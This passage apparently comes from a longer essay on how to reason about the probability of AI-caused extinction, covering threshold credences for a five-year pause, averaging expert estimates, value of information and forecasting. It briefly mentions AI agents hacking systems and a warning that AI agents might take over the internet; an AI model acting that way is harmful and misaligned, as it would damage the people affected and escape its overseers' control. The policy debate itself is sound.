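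Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probabilities given for AI extinction lack support. They say they largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. The podcast Doom Debates accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), but that criticism does not apply to their argument. In Bayesian reasoning, a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a person's degrees of belief only have to be consistent with one another, and a set of wild guesses can pass that test.

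The test still has some value. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines two people who put the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given the attack a 1% chance and raises their extinction estimate to one in a thousand, while the second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, uses the example to show how people can use numbers to find out what they disagree about.

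Her example contains a mistake that supports her case. Someone who sees a 1% chance of the attack, and would put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand if it happened, must already put the chance of extinction at one in 100,000 or higher, which is at least ten times the figure she gives. Nobody could have spotted this inconsistency if the first person had said only that extinction was "very unlikely".

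### What doing nothing assumes

A government that rejects the probability estimates must still decide what to allow. The five-year pause described earlier, which halves the risk, has a threshold credence of 7.6% if only present lives count. A government that accepts those figures but refuses the pause is acting as though the risk were below 7.6%. It needs a view on whether the risk is above or below that threshold, even if it can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 3%. If it refuses because it doubts that a pause would halve the risk, it is relying on an estimate of the risk reduction instead.

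Narayanan and Kapoor take such a view themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be so confident if nobody can estimate the risk, and Hickman asked by how much it would increase. They have a partial defence, because people can sometimes tell whether something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Anyone can tell that removing a smoke alarm makes a house more dangerous without knowing the chance of a fire. But people dispute whether restricting AI is like removing a smoke alarm or installing one, and no validated method settles that either.

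The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz also finds it hard to avoid an implicit estimate. The Irish Times quotes her as writing that predictions of AI catastrophe vary so much "because we are clueless", yet she thinks the superforecasters, who gave low estimates, are probably closer to the truth. Anyone using her advice to decide whether to campaign would rely on her view of the superforecasters.

Campaigners make the opposite mistake if they assume a probability of 1% without defending it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and precautions. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to arguments that give a bold claim a modest probability without offering substantial new evidence for it. That objection is fair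 when the stakes are so large that the argument depends entirely on the 1%. But a sceptic who prefers 0.001% also needs to explain why the probability should be a thousand times smaller.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought the approach was hopeless for AI because AI risk has no natural baseline. Estimates of asteroid risk can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, but nobody can separate AI from human efforts to control it, since companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. This is a good reason to distrust a bare p(doom). But a person choosing between two courses only has to compare the risk under each, and doesn't need to imagine a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe.

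Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. Their follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), argues that society spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even leaving superintelligence aside. In 2019, just before COVID-19, an international panel estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments have ignored most of the recommendations that at least 11 such panels and commissions have made since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor even think Amodei's warning that AI agents might take over the internet deserves study.

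Someone whose credence in extinction is 2% and someone whose credence is 60% could both campaign for better cyber defences and disease surveillance. But the person at 60% would find these measures badly inadequate, because a policy that is worthwhile at every credence need not be the best one at any particular credence. One reader asked whether governments shouldn't also check that their policies help if the risk is high.

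In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor treat warnings of extinction as sincere but wrong, and as bad for AI safety. They point out that Coxon's resignation got vastly more attention than the summer's hacking by AI agents, and blame the media for favouring extinction over better-grounded concerns. But they also say the hacks got few headlines because voters give AI a low priority, hacks are in the news every day, and no ordinary person is known to have been harmed. All of these reasons applied before Coxon posted anything, so they count against blaming him for the earlier lack of coverage.

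### What a state must justify and what a citizen may do

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about method rests on *public justification*, the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecaster's number must be able to explain it to the public. This matters most when a policy burdens some people more than others. A ban on releasing *open models*, AI systems that anyone can download and modify, would mainly burden the people and companies who build on them.

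The principle protects AI companies less than it first appears to. A citizen who thinks superintelligence may kill her can say that the state is exposing her to danger based on the controversial belief that companies will keep superintelligence under control. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state coerces nobody by leaving a company alone, which is convincing if the company endangers only itself. But states require evidence of safety before anyone opens a nuclear reactor or sells a new medicine, and nobody thinks the public must first prove the medicine dangerous. Much of the dispute about the burden of proof is about whether building advanced AI is more like publishing software or opening a reactor.

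Citizens are freer than states to act on a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor say they question the use of these forecasts only in public policy, and that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. Someone who gives money to alignment research, joins Gowers on his panel or argues with their neighbours forces nobody to do anything.

Lobbying for a ban is different, because the lobbyist is asking the state to use force. The lobbyist must eventually offer reasons that others can examine, and "I put it at 20%" isn't one. The Hugging Face attack is a better reason, as is an admission by a company's own staff that they have no plan for aligning superintelligence. But it would be circular to tell citizens not to campaign until their belief is uncontroversial, since public argument is one of the main ways a controversial belief gains or loses acceptance. The principle therefore limits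 the grounds a campaigner should offer for a law much more than the hours they should spend campaigning.

### Combining 0.1% with 20%

A citizen who is free to act on a credence must still form one, usually from the opinions of experts who disagree. The method of combining those opinions can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose a citizen trusts two experts equally, and one puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% while the other puts it at 20%. Averaging the two gives about 10%.

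The voter could instead average them on the log-odds scale. This amounts to taking the *geometric mean of the odds*, which for two experts means multiplying their odds together and taking the square root:

√(0.001/0.999 × 0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.0158.

Odds of 0.0158 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 1.6%. The voter should support the five-year pause under the first method and oppose it under the second, even though the experts and the trust placed in each are the same.

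The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the correct theory of how advanced AI will behave, and the voter has no idea which, the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, so the voter's credence should be the plain average. If both experts are reading much the same evidence, and each misjudges it by some random factor, averaging their log-odds tends to cancel the errors.

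Each method can also give one expert too much influence. With the geometric method, a wildly overconfident sceptic can almost cancel out the other expert's estimate. If the optimist said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the result would be about 0.002%, while the plain average would still be 10%. Plain averaging favours an alarmist, because anyone who gives a tenth of their trust to an expert who says 20% will end up at 2% or more, whatever the others think.

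Real opinions vary widely enough for this to matter. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the spacing were perfectly even, the median would be about 3% and the mean about 14%.

Robins's change of method, described earlier, shows how much this can matter. His own reasoning gave 42.22% in 2026, not much more than the year before. But he says his old way of adjusting for outside evidence, such as other people's forecasts, had lowered his estimate by more than a factor of ten.

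Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the probabilities in a calculation could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A few very dangerous possibilities can pull the average up, and he thinks the true risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not below 3%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the essay greatly exaggerated how confident anyone should be in geometric averaging. Bates replied that he had sounded more certain than he meant to, and that there was also a reasonable argument for simple averages.

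The average is usually what matters when deciding whether to pay for protection. Most houses never burn down, so the typical loss from fire is zero, but an insurer that based its premiums on the typical loss would soon go bankrupt. Bates's picture is more useful for deciding what to investigate. If the world is either fairly safe or very dangerous, learning which may be worth more than acting on an average of the two.

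### When to find out first

The five-year pause leads to up to 310 million deaths. If the risk of extinction is 20%, halving it saves 820 million lives in expectation, a net gain of 510 million. If the risk is 0.1%, halving it saves only about 4 million, a net loss of 306 million. A voter who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right expects a net gain of 102 million lives from pausing. If the voter could find out first, they would pause only if the risk were 20%, and would expect to gain 255 million. Finding out would therefore add 153 million lives in expectation, more than the 102 million gained by pausing without knowing.

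But the inquiry takes time, and the disaster might come first. If it takes a year, the voter should still investigate before pausing unless more than about 37% of the danger falls within that year. Someone who expects superintelligence next spring should act now, while someone who expects it in 2045 should probably investigate first. There is also no point in investigating if the answer wouldn't change the decision. If a letter is worth signing even at 0.1%, no further research is needed, provided signing does no harm.

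Physicists once answered a question of this sort. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared the energy such a reaction could release with the energy the air would lose. They calculated that the losses would be greater, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

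The inquiry suited the decision well. A few physicists could do it, the work itself carried no risk of an explosion, and a bad answer would have stopped the test. According to the article, people who warn about AI should meet the same standard and provide extraordinary evidence. But Bethe and his colleagues took seriously the possibility that the atmosphere could ignite without first demanding extraordinary evidence for it. They looked for evidence that it couldn't, which is much closer to what critics of AI companies are asking for.

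Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have called off the bomb if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe insisted there had been no chance at all. But even physicists can overlook something, as in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's general point that the chance of an error in the assessment often matters more than the small risk being estimated.

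Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, so the next best thing may be to forecast events that people can check. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. He reports forecasts of a less than 0.5% chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. People can judge the forecasts by whether AI causes the smaller disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting AI's progress on benchmarks and its effects on the economy.

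Extrapolating from small disasters to extinction is still a big leap. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has killed too few people to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, while people are worried about future ones. An accurate forecast can also miss what matters. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think hard enough about whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. This is a reason to study how AI could cause disaster as well as how likely it is to do so, as Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends.

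Evidence also might not change anyone's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed theirs. But in November 2026, after METR reported on how fast AI was accelerating AI research, many people greatly revised their expectations of when superintelligence would arrive. In *AI #194* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks some of them revised too much.

Even a forecast that people believe may not help with a particular decision. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI accident will kill a thousand people by 2030 if the pessimistic expert is right, and a 10% chance if the optimist is. The voter's credence in extinction should rise from 10% to 15% if the accident happens and fall to 8.8% if it doesn't. Both figures are above the 7.6% threshold for supporting the five-year pause, so the voter would support it either way and would gain nothing by waiting.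 But someone who gave the pessimist only a third of their trust would start at 6.7% and oppose the pause. The accident would raise their credence to 12% and change their decision.
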